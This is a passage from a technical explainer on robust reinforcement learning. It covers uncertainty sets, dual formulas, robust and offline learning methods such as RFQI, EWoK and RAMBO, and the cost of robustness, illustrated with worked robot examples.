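5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until V hardly changes, then choose the action with the largest Q in each state.

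If V changes by at most c in the last round, its error is at most γc/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, stopping when V changes by at most 0.001 leaves an error of at most 0.099.

A task with a fixed number of steps needs no discounting, and one round per step gives the exact answer. Suppose the warehouse robot has a TV radius of 0.01 for fast steps and 0 for slow ones. If V is the value of still holding the box after the next step, a fast step is worth 1 + 0.99V and a slow one 0.9 + V, so driving fast is better when V is below 10. V is 9.56 with ten steps left and 10.47 with eleven, so the robot should drive fast for the last 11 steps and slowly before that. This policy collects 90.6 in the real warehouse.

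For state-rectangular sets, the best policy may be random, so each round must instead solve a small game in every state, in which the policy assigns probabilities to actions and the adversary responds with a kernel. Grand-Clément uses this connection with game theory throughout his account of robust MDPs. For both kinds of rectangular set, computing time grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and the effective horizon, if the set has a manageable description.

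A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 460 rounds, step 2 requires 4.6 million minimizations, each over as many as 1,000 probabilities, so speeding up step 2 makes a large practical difference.

### Searching over one number

For the common divergence sets, we can replace the search over distributions with a search over a single number. Mathematicians call the new problem the dual of the original. For a KL set of radius ρ around the nominal distribution P⁰, the lowest expected value equals

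max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ ln Σ P⁰(s′) exp(−V(s′)/λ) − λρ }.

We can think of λ as the adversary's penalty per unit of divergence. For a given λ, its best response is to multiply each nominal probability by exp(−V(s′)/λ) and rescale the results to sum to 1. This makes bad outcomes more likely and good ones less likely, and the distortion grows as λ shrinks. In ordinary cases, the best λ is the one at which the distorted distribution's divergence from the nominal one equals the radius.

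The icy ramp gives a quick check. Its payoff is 10 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise, and the radius is 0.14. The best multiplier is about 6.42. The sum inside the logarithm is then 0.05 + 0.95 × exp(−10/6.42) ≈ 0.25, and the formula gives

−6.42 × ln 0.25 − 6.42 × 0.14 ≈ 8.9 − 0.9 = 8.0.

The distorted success rate is 0.20/0.25 = 0.80, which matches the earlier calculation. Other multipliers give lower values, about 7.0 for λ = 3 and 7.2 for λ = 15. Stopping the search early can therefore only make the result too cautious.

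The TV formula, which we can rearrange from the one in Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, is

max over η of { Σ P⁰(s′) min(V(s′), η) − ρ(η − V_min) },

where V_min is the lowest value of any state and η ranges from V_min upwards. The worst case takes a total probability of ρ from the best next states and moves it to the worst state. Suppose the next state is worth 10, 6 or 0, with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the radius is 0.15. The adversary removes all 0.1 from the best outcome and another 0.05 from the middle one, which leaves 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. In the formula, η = 6 gives the same result, 0.9 × 6 − 0.15 × 6 = 4.5.

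Apart from V_min, both formulas depend only on averages under the nominal kernel. A learner can estimate these averages from the simulator's samples, even though the worst case is taken over kernels it has never sampled. The alternative is to reweight the samples to imitate other kernels, but Panaganti and colleagues warn that such estimates often vary widely.

### How pessimism compounds

The adversary can change the transition probabilities at every step, so its effect compounds. Suppose the robot has to cross two icy ramps and earns a reward of 10 only if both crossings succeed. In the simulator, each crossing succeeds with probability 0.95, so both succeed with probability 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90. A TV radius of 0.1 lets the adversary lower the probability for each crossing to 0.85. Robust value iteration starts at the second ramp, which has a value of 0.85 × 10 = 8.5, and then gives the first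 a value of 0.85 × 8.5 ≈ 7.2. The overall success rate is therefore 0.72 in the worst case. This is 18 percentage points lower than in the simulator, compared with 10 points lower for a single ramp. With ten ramps, the success rate falls from 0.60 to 0.20.

These numbers are appropriate if the simulator underestimates the ice everywhere. But if only one of the two ramps could be as bad as 0.85, the true worst case is 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 0.81. Unlike the "lightning does not strike twice" model, ordinary robust value iteration cannot use that knowledge.

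### Charging the adversary for deviating

The regularized robust MDP replaces the radius with the penalty described earlier, a charge of β per unit of divergence D from the nominal distribution. Its Bellman equation is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over all P of [ Σ P(s′) V(s′) + β D(P, P⁰) ].

With a KL penalty, the minimum is −β ln Σ P⁰(s′) exp(−V(s′)/β). This is the dual formula with the multiplier fixed at β and the last term removed, so no search is needed. A TV penalty also needs no search. The adversary moves probability only when doing so lowers the value by more than β, so the minimum is the nominal average of V with every value capped at V_min + β. A chi-squared penalty generally requires a search over one number.

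Regularized values are harder to interpret than robust values. With a KL penalty and β = 6.42, the worst success rate on the ramp is again 0.80, but the ramp has a value of 8.9 because the return includes the adversary's penalty of 0.9. The ramp therefore looks better than the corridor, which has a value of 8, although the two tie at a fixed radius of 0.14. The return a policy can guarantee under a particular kernel is its regularized value minus β times that kernel's divergence, discounted and summed over the run.

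The effect of the penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards. If success on the ramp earned a reward of 100 and β stayed at 6.42, the worst kernel would make failure almost certain. With a fixed radius of 0.14, the worst success rate would still be 0.80. An engineer who rescales the rewards must therefore rescale β too. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025) cites a result that, for a given starting distribution, some β gives the same optimal value as a fixed radius. But the best multiplier for a fixed radius usually differs between states, so a single β spreads the adversary's distortion across states differently than a fixed radius does.

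The penalized version suits learning algorithms that would otherwise have to solve an inner problem at every update. A fixed radius is better when the engineer can bound the simulator's error and wants a guaranteed return.

### When there are too many states for a table

A robot whose state consists of ten quantities, each divided into 100 levels, has 10²⁰ states. No computer can store a value for each, so the learner has to represent Q or the policy with a function that has far fewer parameters.

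Linear functions keep the most structure. In the factor model that Gu and colleagues use, the robust Q is a weighted sum of d unknown numbers, one for each shared factor, so each round needs only d inner minimizations. Choosing the best action is still difficult when the actions are continuous, such as motor torques. Gu and colleagues therefore learn a randomized policy that starts from a reference policy, which can be a controller that engineers already trust, and shifts probability towards actions with a higher robust Q. They tested the method only on a simulated linear MDP, and few machines have dynamics that are linear in features known beforehand.

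Robust fitted Q-iteration, or RFQI, by Panaganti and colleagues, works with neural networks and a fixed record of transitions from the nominal environment. One network, f, approximates Q, and another, g, approximates the best η for each state and action. To avoid searching all states for V_min, the method assumes that there is a fail state with zero reward from which the system never recovers, such as a robot lying on the floor. V_min is then 0, and each round has two steps:

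1. With f fixed and V(s′) equal to its largest value in the next state, train g to minimize the average of max(g(s, a) − V(s′), 0) − (1−ρ)g(s, a) over the record.
2. Train a new f to predict r + γ[(1−ρ)g(s, a) − max(g(s, a) − V(s′), 0)].

In the first step, the network g learns the level that the next state's value exceeds with probability ρ. This level marks the part of the distribution the adversary would remove. Training this single network replaces a separate search for every state and action.

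Panaganti and colleagues trained RFQI on data from standard simulators and then tested it with altered physics. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they changed the stiffness of the leg joints. As the change grew, RFQI's reward barely moved at first and then fell more slowly than that of two non-robust methods. On CartPole, RFQI did about as well as a method trained on several versions of the simulator, although RFQI had data from only one.

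Robust policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They find the worst kernel for the current policy, calculate which small change to the policy would raise its return under that kernel, make the change and repeat. These methods don't need a Bellman equation, so researchers hoped they would also work for uncertainty sets that are not rectangular. Several papers claimed to prove that they always approach the best robust policy.

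*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* disproves that claim with an example that has three states, two actions and two possible kernels. The worst-case cost is 0.505 for always choosing one action and 0.1 for always choosing the other. Yet every small change to the worse policy raises its worst-case cost, so a gradient method that starts there stays nearby. The guarantee holds for state-action rectangular sets and for regularized problems. The question is open for state-rectangular sets, even though value iteration solves problems with those sets.

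### Simulating the worst kernel

Another approach changes the training data instead of the learning algorithm. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (Wang, Gadot and colleagues, 2024) presents a version called EWoK, for "estimating the worst kernel", which uses the exponential form of the worst KL kernel. After each action, EWoK draws N possible next states from the simulator and selects one with probability proportional to exp(−V(s′)/κ), where κ controls the degree of pessimism. The run continues from that state, and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train on the resulting data.

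EWoK's effect depends on N. With κ = 6.42, it should lower the ramp's success rate to 0.80. But when N = 5, the rate falls only to 0.87, because 77% of batches contain only successes and leave no failure to select. The rate approaches 0.80 as N grows. Like KL sets, EWoK cannot add outcomes that the simulator never produces, so it has no effect if the simulator is deterministic and all N states are identical.

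Wang, Gadot and colleagues therefore added noise to their simulators. They trained policies at one noise setting and tested them at others, on CartPole and on three tasks with a simulated two-legged walker. The learning algorithms' performance fell less with EWoK than without it, but on the running task they scored lower with EWoK at the original setting.

Jiao and Li do something similar for TV sets. When the observed next state has a value above a threshold, their algorithm updates Q as if the worst state had occurred. It estimates the thresholds from one continuous run, so it never has to reset the simulator to repeat an action. For each state and action, it stores only a few numbers, while a full estimate of the kernel needs one for every possible next state. Their proof covers only values stored in a table, and the method is specific to TV sets.

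### Learning from a fixed record

Offline data can bring the two kinds of scarcity together, and a cautious learner needs a margin for each:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over P within ρ of P̂ of Σ P(s′) V(s′) − b(s, a).

P̂ is the kernel estimated from the record. Taking the minimum guards against a change of environment. The penalty b, which is larger where data are scarce, accounts for errors in P̂. Researchers call this combination double pessimism. *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies it with linear function approximation, estimating the robust values by regression on the record.

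Suppose 19 of the 20 recorded crossings of the icy ramp succeeded. The estimated success rate is 0.95, with a standard error of about 0.05. A penalty of two standard errors lowers the ramp's value from 9.5 to about 8.5, and a TV radius of 0.1 lowers it further to 7.5. With 2,000 crossings and the same success rate, the penalty shrinks to 0.1 and the value rises to 8.4. More records of the same kind cannot remove the 1.0 reduction from the TV radius, because it allows for a change of environment.

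The uncertainty set can also replace the penalty. *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (2023) gives each state-action pair its own radius, so that pairs with few records can have larger sets. If a pair has no records, the estimated model assigns equal probability to every next state.

RAMBO, by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, extends this idea to neural networks. It first trains a model of the environment to predict the recorded transitions. Then it alternates between improving the policy inside the model and adjusting the model to minimize

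λ × (the policy's value in the model) − (the average log-likelihood of the recorded transitions).

The second term keeps the model accurate where there are data. Elsewhere, the first term pushes the model towards predicting bad outcomes, so the policy learns to avoid situations that the data don't cover.

Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on D4RL, a standard collection of records from simulated robots, where an expert scores about 100. On the 12 locomotion datasets it averaged 68.9, compared with 57.9 without the adversarial adjustment. For the 68.9 average, they tried three settings per dataset and kept the one that did best when tested in the environment, which an offline user could not do. Choosing the setting from the training records alone gave an average of 65.5. In maze tasks, RAMBO averaged 11, while the best method without a learned model scored 63.

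RAMBO guards against gaps in the recorded data, and these tests took place in the same environment that produced the data. In *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed the environment slightly by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 5% of each change in state. RAMBO's average score on nine of the locomotion datasets fell from 82.7 to 66.0.

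Their own method, ROMBRL, also trains a policy against an adversarial model. RAMBO treats the model as fixed while it improves the policy, whereas ROMBRL's policy update accounts for how the worst model would shift in response to a change in the policy. During training, ROMBRL also adjusts the weight on fitting the data, which RAMBO keeps fixed. ROMBRL averaged 92.8 without noise and 93.4 with it. The best competitor scored 95.9 without noise but fell to 85.3 with it.

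These results are promising, but they come from three training runs per task, and zero-mean noise is a mild kind of mismatch. A consistent mismatch, such as a floor that is always more slippery than in the recorded data, could affect the rankings differently.

### Which guarantees survive neural networks

The dual formulas hold for any V, including one that a neural network has learned badly. In RFQI, a poorly trained g can therefore only make the average training target too low, apart from sampling error. Methods that search for the worst kernel directly can instead overestimate the robust value. For example, if RAMBO's gradient steps stop short of the worst model, the policy's value in the model they reach is higher than its robust value.

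The contraction argument does not survive in general. After each Bellman update, the learner has to fit a network to the new values, and fitting can enlarge errors at states the data rarely cover. The rounds may then fail to converge. Panaganti and colleagues prove an error bound for RFQI without relying on tables, but it has demanding conditions:

- The record must cover every state and action that any policy could reach in the nominal environment.
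- The networks must be able to represent the robust Bellman updates and the best g closely.
- Each round of training must find the best fit to the data.

Even then, some error remains no matter how much data the learner has, because the networks cannot represent the answer exactly. In practice, nobody can verify these conditions for a large network. The bound also does little to predict how methods rank in experiments. In Chen, Xu and colleagues' noisy tests on all 12 datasets, RFQI had the lowest average of nine methods, at 30.9.

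The positive results for policy gradients in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* assume a separate adjustable probability for every action in every state. A neural policy shares parameters between states, so it can get stuck at a suboptimal policy even when the uncertainty set is rectangular. EWoK's convergence proof assumes a fixed policy and exact values, but the practical algorithm changes the policy throughout training and estimates the values with a network. The algorithm also uses the same κ in every state, so the radius of the uncertainty set it guards against varies from state to state.

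RAMBO's theory guarantees that a policy's value in the worst plausible model is, with high probability, no higher than its value in the environment that produced the record. This guarantee requires the true environment to be among the plausible models and the search to find the worst of them. The practical algorithm replaces the limit on the model's error with a fixed weight and provides no way to confirm that it has found the worst model. ROMBRL's update rule is guaranteed to converge only to a local solution, and only from a starting point close enough to it. The robust value computed by any of these networks is therefore an estimate, not a guaranteed lower bound on the return in deployment.

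## Trading nominal performance for robustness when data are few

The radius of the uncertainty set determines how much nominal performance a robust policy gives up. In the ramp example, raising the KL radius past 0.14 switches the robot's route from the ramp to the corridor. If the simulator is right, this switch reduces performance by 1.5 per run.

Longer tasks allow finer choices. In the warehouse robot's 100-step task, suppose we set the TV radius to 0 for slow steps and vary it for fast ones. As the radius for fast steps grows, the robust policy waits longer before driving fast.

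| Radius for fast steps | Fast steps at the end of the run | Return if the grip never fails | Return if it fails on 1% of fast steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 or less | 100 | 100 | 63.4 |
| 0.002 | 53 | 95.3 | 83.6 |
| 0.005 | 22 | 92.2 | 90.0 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 91.1 | 90.6 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 90.6 | 90.5 |

*The robust policy at each radius, and what it collects in two possible warehouses.*

A radius of 0.005 is only half the true slip rate, but it recovers almost all of the reward that a robust policy can recover. If the grip never fails, this radius lowers the reward by 7.8. Doubling the radius lowers that reward by another 1.1 and raises the reward in the real warehouse by about half a point.

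### The charge of over-conservatism

The worst-case objective does not account for how likely the worst environment is. *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning* (You, Yu and colleagues, 2022) argues that in many applications the worst case is extremely rare, such as extreme weather for a self-driving car or a power failure in a robot. A policy optimized for that case earns less reward in all the others.

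To make the charge precise, suppose that only two environments are possible, the nominal one and a bad one. The robust policy costs c in the nominal environment and gains g in the bad one, compared with the ordinary policy. It has the higher average return only if the probability of the bad environment exceeds

c / (c + g).

If the ramp's success rate in the bad environment is 0.70, the ramp is worth 7 there and taking the corridor instead gains 1. The corridor then breaks even when the probability of the bad environment is 1.5/(1.5 + 1) = 0.6. If that probability is only 0.1, a robot that takes the corridor loses an average of 1.25 per run compared with taking the ramp. For the warehouse robot with a radius of 0.01, the break-even probability is about 0.25, because driving slowly loses 8.9 in one warehouse and gains 27.2 in the other.

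People who must avoid rare disasters can reply that the reward understates the harm. Suppose a failed crossing wrecks the robot and counts as −20 instead of 0. The ramp is then worth 8.5 in the simulator and 1 in the bad environment, and the break-even probability falls to about 0.07. But an engineer who knows how harmful a wreck is can include that harm in the reward and maximize the ordinary average, so this reply alone does not justify a worst-case objective.

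A better reply is that the probability of the bad environment may be unknown, and the owner may not get to average over environments. If a company runs 1,000 robots over the same ramp and the ramp is slippery, it is slippery for all of them, and good results at someone else's site do not make up for the loss. A company that could not survive such a loss has reason to choose the corridor even when the probability of the bad environment is well below break-even.

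### Setting the radius from data

In principle, the data should determine the radius of the uncertainty set. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes the set as typically reflecting the confidence level of a model estimated from samples. But researchers often choose the set by hand. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, call this common practice and defend it, arguing that practitioners often know their domain well.

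Concentration bounds give a radius directly. Suppose we observe n transitions from one state and action, with S possible next states. With probability at least 1 − δ, the TV distance between the observed frequencies and the true distribution is at most

√( ln((2^S − 2)/δ) / (2n) ).

For two possible outcomes and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.43 after 10 observations, 0.14 after 100 and 0.043 after 1,000. With ten possible outcomes, it is 0.70 after 10 observations, which rules out very little. Halving the radius takes four times as many observations. A guarantee that covers many state-action pairs needs a smaller δ for each pair. With 10,000 pairs and 1,000 observations of each, the radius for two outcomes rises from 0.043 to 0.080.

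Because the ramp has only two outcomes, an exact calculation gives a tighter answer. Suppose the robot has succeeded in all ten of its attempts to cross the real ramp. If the true success rate were p, this would happen with probability p¹⁰, which is below 5% for any p under 0.74. The 95% lower bound on the success rate is therefore 0.74. At that rate the ramp is worth 7.4, so the robust policy takes the corridor despite the ramp's perfect record. A KL set around the simulator would need a radius of 0.24 to include a success rate that low.

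Fourteen straight successes raise the bound just above 0.80, and the robot then takes the ramp. If one crossing fails, the robot needs 22 crossings in total to raise the bound above 0.80. Even if the simulator's success rate of 0.95 is exactly right, the first 14 crossings all succeed only 49% of the time, so a cautious engineer with few data will often reject the better route.

This calculation assumes that the corridor's success rate is perfect. If that rate is also estimated from ten trials, all successful, its lower bound is 0.74 too and the corridor's worst-case value is 5.9, so the ramp is again the better choice. Testing only the route that looks risky may therefore lead an engineer to favour an untested one.

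More simulation cannot replace these trials, because the radius also has to cover the gap between the simulator and reality. Applying the concentration bound to simulated samples would give a radius that shrinks towards zero as the simulation runs, but if the real success rate were 0.70, the TV distance between the simulator and reality would stay at 0.25.

To construct a Bayesian credible set, the engineer starts with a prior distribution that expresses earlier beliefs about the success rate, updates it with the real trials, and keeps a region that holds, say, 95% of the resulting probability. If every success rate is equally likely at the start, ten successes in ten crossings put 95% of the probability above 0.76. If the engineer instead treats the simulator as equivalent to 20 real crossings with 19 successes, this lower limit rises to 0.90.

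But that second prior alone puts the limit at 0.85, so the robot would take the ramp before making any real crossings. This may be reasonable if the same simulator has been accurate on similar ramps. Otherwise, using this prior means assuming what the trials were meant to test.

Cross-validation can choose the radius without a formula. The engineer trains a policy at each of several radii, tests them on real runs held out from training, and keeps the radius that does best. This measures real performance directly, but a handful of runs can easily mislead. A ramp with a real success rate of 0.70 produces five successes in five crossings 17% of the time, and the engineer would then choose it over the corridor. Runs on dry days also don't measure performance on wet ones. Because the engineer keeps the best of several scores, the winning score tends to be too high, so the engineer needs fresh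 runs to estimate the policy's real return.

When real trials are expensive, it is best to run only those that could change which route the robot takes. After ten successful crossings, four more successes would lead the robot to switch from the corridor to the ramp, gaining 1.5 per run if the simulator is right.

### How large the price is

Theory gives one condition under which robustness costs little. Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, study tasks that run indefinitely, where the aim is the highest long-run average reward per step. They use TV sets with radius at most σ. They prove that at least one policy that is optimal in the nominal environment has a worst-case average reward no more than

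σH₀

below the nominal optimum. No policy's worst case can exceed the nominal optimum, so this policy is also within σH₀ of the best robust policy.

H₀ depends on how much the starting state matters. A bias function gives, for each state, the extra total reward a run collects by starting there, relative to the long-run average. H₀ is the difference between the function's highest and lowest values under the best nominal policy, or 1 if that difference is less than 1. (If several bias functions fit, Yang and colleagues use the one with the smallest difference.) H₀ acts like a horizon because it limits how much reward the system can lose to one disturbance before it recovers.

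Suppose a helper returns any dropped box to the warehouse robot one step later. The robot loses one step's reward per drop, so H₀ = 1. With a radius of 0.01, driving fast throughout still guarantees an average of 0.99 per step, and slowing down gains nothing. If the helper takes 30 steps, H₀ = 30 and the guarantee falls to 0.70. The actual worst-case average is 0.77 if only fast steps can cause drops. Driving slowly guarantees 0.9, so robustness is now worth considering.

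The result does not apply if nobody ever returns the box, because Yang and colleagues assume that the long-run average reward never depends on the starting state. This assumption rules out permanent failures. As with the simulation lemma, a small mismatch causes a large loss of reward when mistakes are irreversible.

Yang and colleagues also describe a procedure that uses the data to choose between ordinary and robust planning. It computes candidate policies of both kinds, calculates a lower confidence bound on each one's worst-case average reward, and returns the policy with the highest bound. But the engineer must still supply the radius, because all the samples come from the nominal environment.

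A robust policy may perform almost as well in the nominal environment as an ordinary policy that is fragile. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (2022) gives an example in which going left is optimal in the nominal environment but does much worse after a small change in the transition probabilities. Going right is nearly optimal before the change and optimal after it. In three small models in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026), ordinary planning had worst-case average rewards of −2, −1 and 0.1, while the best robust policies had 0, −0.075 and 0.4. In two of the models, the ordinary planner chose the risky policy however long it ran, because it was optimizing for the nominal model.

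In several experiments, robustness also reduced nominal performance only slightly. In one example in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, policies for state-rectangular sets had nominal returns between 97.8 and 99.3, on a scale where the best nominal return is 100. The robust policy for a factor set was identical to the ordinary one, and the paper suggests that robustness may have been unnecessary there.

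Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, studied a classic control problem. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus random noise, the controller sees only noisy measurements, and costs grow with the square of the state and action. An adversary chooses the noise distributions from a Wasserstein or KL set. In ten small random problems, the robust controller had far lower worst-case costs than the ordinary one, especially when the set's radius was large, and its cost under the nominal noise was barely higher.

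If the controller could observe the state exactly and the noise averaged zero, the best controller would be the same for every noise distribution, so robustness would not reduce nominal performance. Noisy measurements make the distribution matter, but Taşkesen and colleagues prove that the adversary's best choice is to make the noise larger. An engineer can therefore get much of the protection by designing an ordinary controller for noisier conditions. However, this problem assumes that the linear response to each action is known exactly, so the result does not guarantee protection for a robot whose motors or friction differ from the simulator's.

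Mankowitz and colleagues varied the physics by training policies against three hand-picked versions of each of nine simulated tasks, such as three pole lengths in a balancing task. The robust policies beat the ordinary ones in changed environments on all nine tasks. They also compared the policies in the nominal environment on two tasks, and the robust policies were competitive on both. The choice of training versions still mattered. On a pendulum task, they changed the largest training length from 1.2 metres to 1.3, 1.4 and 2.0 and tested on lengths from 1.5 to 1.7. Performance improved as the largest training length approached the test lengths.

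Robust training can also reduce performance substantially. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with a fixed KL radius of 1. That is a very large set. On the icy ramp, it would allow the success rate to fall from 0.95 to about 0.44. They then tested the policies with physical parameters changed at random by up to 10%. With PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, ordinary training gave an average return of 1,625 on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, while robust training gave 477. On the one-legged Hopper, the averages were 1,083 and 529, respectively.

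The policies do not seem to have gained robustness in exchange for these losses. When Satheesh and colleagues changed the parameters by up to 50%, the robust policies still did worse, with 293 against 611 on Walker2d and 267 against 416 on Hopper. The large radius probably made the task too hard for PPO to learn, since the same radius caused little or no loss on Walker2d with two other learning algorithms. An engineer who sees a large drop in nominal return should check whether the policy improved in the bad environments before calling the drop a trade-off.

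*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports cases that are closer to a real trade-off, using attacks that alter the robot's observations but not its dynamics. On Walker2d, adding a penalty for changing actions in response to small changes in observations lowered one method's nominal return from 6,403 to 4,800, but raised its return under the strongest attack from 185 to 4,444. The penalty therefore raises the average return if such attacks occur in more than 27% of runs. On Hopper, the method with the best return under attack scored only 359 higher there than the method with the best nominal return, and 938 lower without attacks, so it has the higher average return only if attacks occur in more than 72% of runs.

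### Objectives between the average and the worst case

Researchers have proposed several objectives that are less extreme than maximizing worst-case performance. To compare them, suppose the real ramp has a success rate of 0.95 with probability 0.8 and 0.70 with probability 0.2. The corridor is always worth 8.

| Objective | Ramp | Corridor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 7 | 8 | corridor |
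| Average (soft-robust) | 9 | 8 | ramp |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 20% | 7 | 8 | corridor |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 50% | 8.5 | 8 | ramp |
| Preference weights, k = 1 | 8.6 | 8 | ramp |
| Preference weights, k = 5 | 7.7 | 8 | corridor |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 1 | 1.5 | ramp |
| Nominal return, with a worst case of at least 7.5 | not allowed | 8 | corridor |

*How each objective scores the two routes.*

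The soft-robust objective replaces the worst kernel with an average one. If w(P) is the weight on each kernel in the set, the policy maximizes its return under

P̄ = Σ w(P) P.

Using an average kernel differs from averaging the returns over the set, which is closer to what training across random simulators does. An average kernel in effect draws a new environment at every step. If the robot had to cross ten ramps, the average kernel would give a success rate of 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, whereas the average success rate is 0.48 if all ten ramps share the same friction. In the experiments by Mankowitz and colleagues, soft-robust policies beat ordinary ones on all but one of the nine tasks, but they did not beat the fully robust policies and deteriorated more as the changes grew.

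Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of cases. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. In the ramp example, the choice switches to the corridor when α falls below one third. The engineer must also decide whether a case is an environment, as in the table, or an individual run, as in some methods. If cases are runs, a low return can come from a bad environment or from bad luck. In the simulator, 5% of crossings fail, so the worst 10% of runs on the ramp return 5 on average. An engineer using CVaR over runs would then choose the corridor even if the simulator were exactly right.

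You and colleagues let the user set the balance with preference weights. They rank the environments by the policy's return, from x = 0 for the worst to x = 1 for the best, and weight each one by

W(x) = (k + 1)(1 − x)^k.

With k = 0, every environment counts equally. With k = 21, the worst 10% of environments get about 90% of the weight, which is close to CVaR. As k grows without limit, only the worst case counts.

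Their main algorithm divides the range of physical parameters into blocks, runs the policy once in each block, sorts the blocks by return and updates the policy using the weighted total. The number of blocks needed for an error of ε with d uncertain parameters grows as 1/ε^d, so with two parameters, halving the error takes four times as many blocks. In tests on six simulated robots against four earlier methods and a variant of their own, the algorithm had the highest average return on five robots and the highest return in the worst 10% of runs on four.

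EPOpt, an earlier method in the same tests, trains only on the worst runs. On Hopper, its average return was 1,455, compared with 1,993 for training on randomly varied physics. Its return in the worst 10% of runs was slightly higher, at 664 against 593, but results varied by hundreds of points between training runs, so that gain may be chance. On the simulated Half Cheetah, EPOpt did better on both measures.

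All of these objectives require probabilities for the environments, which are hard to estimate from little data. Ten runs on one ramp help estimate that ramp's properties, but they provide almost no evidence of how often ramps are slippery. You et al. prove that a somewhat inaccurate distribution is harmless, but the permitted inaccuracy shrinks as ε^d. They also offer a version that observes the environment's parameters during training instead of starting from a known distribution. The computation it needs grows as 1/ε^(2d+4), so with two parameters (d = 2), halving ε takes about 256 times as much computation.

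Regret needs no probabilities. It compares a policy with the best policy for each environment, and the aim is to minimize the largest shortfall:

min over π of max over P in U of [ V*(P) − V(π, P) ],

where V*(P) is the best return achievable under kernel P. The ramp's largest regret is 1, in the bad environment, and the corridor's is 1.5, in the nominal one. Taking the ramp 60% of the time at random lowers the largest regret to 0.6. This objective answers the charge of over-conservatism directly, because it counts lost nominal return as a cost. But it suits disaster avoidance badly. An environment in which every policy does poorly adds little regret, however bad the outcome. Computing V*(P) also means solving the task separately for every environment in the set.

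A worst-case constraint keeps nominal return as the objective and adds a floor:

maximize V(π, P⁰) subject to V(π, P) ≥ d for every P in U.

With a floor of 7.5, the robot cannot always take the ramp, but it can take it half the time. This gives a nominal return of 8.75 and a worst case of exactly 7.5. The engineer can set the floor d from a safety or business requirement, which is easier to justify than a weight. The radius still determines which environments the floor covers.

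Andam and colleagues use a version that limits the loss under attack to a chosen percentage of the nominal return. During training, the weight on robustness rises when the estimated loss is above the limit and falls when it is below. On Walker2d, this lowered one method's nominal return by 366 and raised its return under the strongest attack by 3,465, so average return improves if such attacks occur in more than about 10% of runs. On Hopper, the same method did worse than its fixed-weight version both with and without attacks.

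The limit can also be exceeded, because the practical algorithm leaves out part of the bound on the loss. On Hopper, a policy trained with a tolerance of 20% lost 53% of its return under the strongest attack. A stricter limit can make a policy less robust. On Half Cheetah, tightening one method's tolerance from 20% to 10% reduced its return under one type of attack from 4,680 to 888.

### Widening the radius during training

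A curriculum keeps the worst-case objective but starts with a small radius and increases it as the policy improves. Satheesh and colleagues decide how fast to increase it by measuring the marginal price of robustness. For a KL set, the multiplier λ in the dual formula is the rate at which the worst-case value of one step falls as the radius grows. On the icy ramp at a radius of 0.14, λ is 6.42, so raising the radius by 0.01 lowers the ramp's worst-case value by about 0.06. Over a long run, the robust value of a fixed policy falls at the rate

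γ/(1−γ) × (the average of λ over the states and actions visited under the worst kernel).

With γ = 0.99, the first factor is 99, so even a small increase in the radius can lower the robust value sharply. The guaranteed return falls steadily as the radius grows, while the nominal return falls only when the policy changes, as when the robot switches to the corridor.

After each round of training, the method moves the radius towards a target but reduces it in proportion to the marginal loss in performance from a larger radius. A policy that is still fragile therefore trains against a smaller set. In tests with PPO and 10% changes in physics, this curriculum scored 2,015 on Walker2d and 1,280 on Hopper, higher than ordinary training and training with a fixed radius. Raising the radius at a steady rate scored 896 and 894, below ordinary training, so gradual widening alone was not enough.

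The radius stops growing when the pull and the push balance, which can happen well below the target. Part of the improvement over a fixed radius of 1 may therefore come from training against a smaller set. An engineer who uses this method should record the final radius, because the policy has not trained against any larger set.

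## How many training samples a robust policy needs

After an engineer chooses an uncertainty set and its radius, the learner usually still has to estimate the nominal kernel from samples. A robust policy must do well under many kernels instead of one, but whether it needs more samples than an ordinary policy depends on the shape of the set and on how the learner gets its data. All the samples counted here come from the training environment, so they carry no information about how the deployment environment differs from it.

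### The standard rate

Suppose the learner can query a simulator at any state and action. A simple method draws N next states for each state-action pair, treats the observed frequencies as the nominal kernel and runs value iteration on the result. In an ordinary MDP with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, finding a policy within ε of the best one takes a total of

SA / ((1−γ)³ε²)

samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. Shi and colleagues use this rate as their benchmark, because no method can beat it on every MDP. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100, and an error of ε = 1 takes about a million samples per pair. Halving ε takes four times as many.

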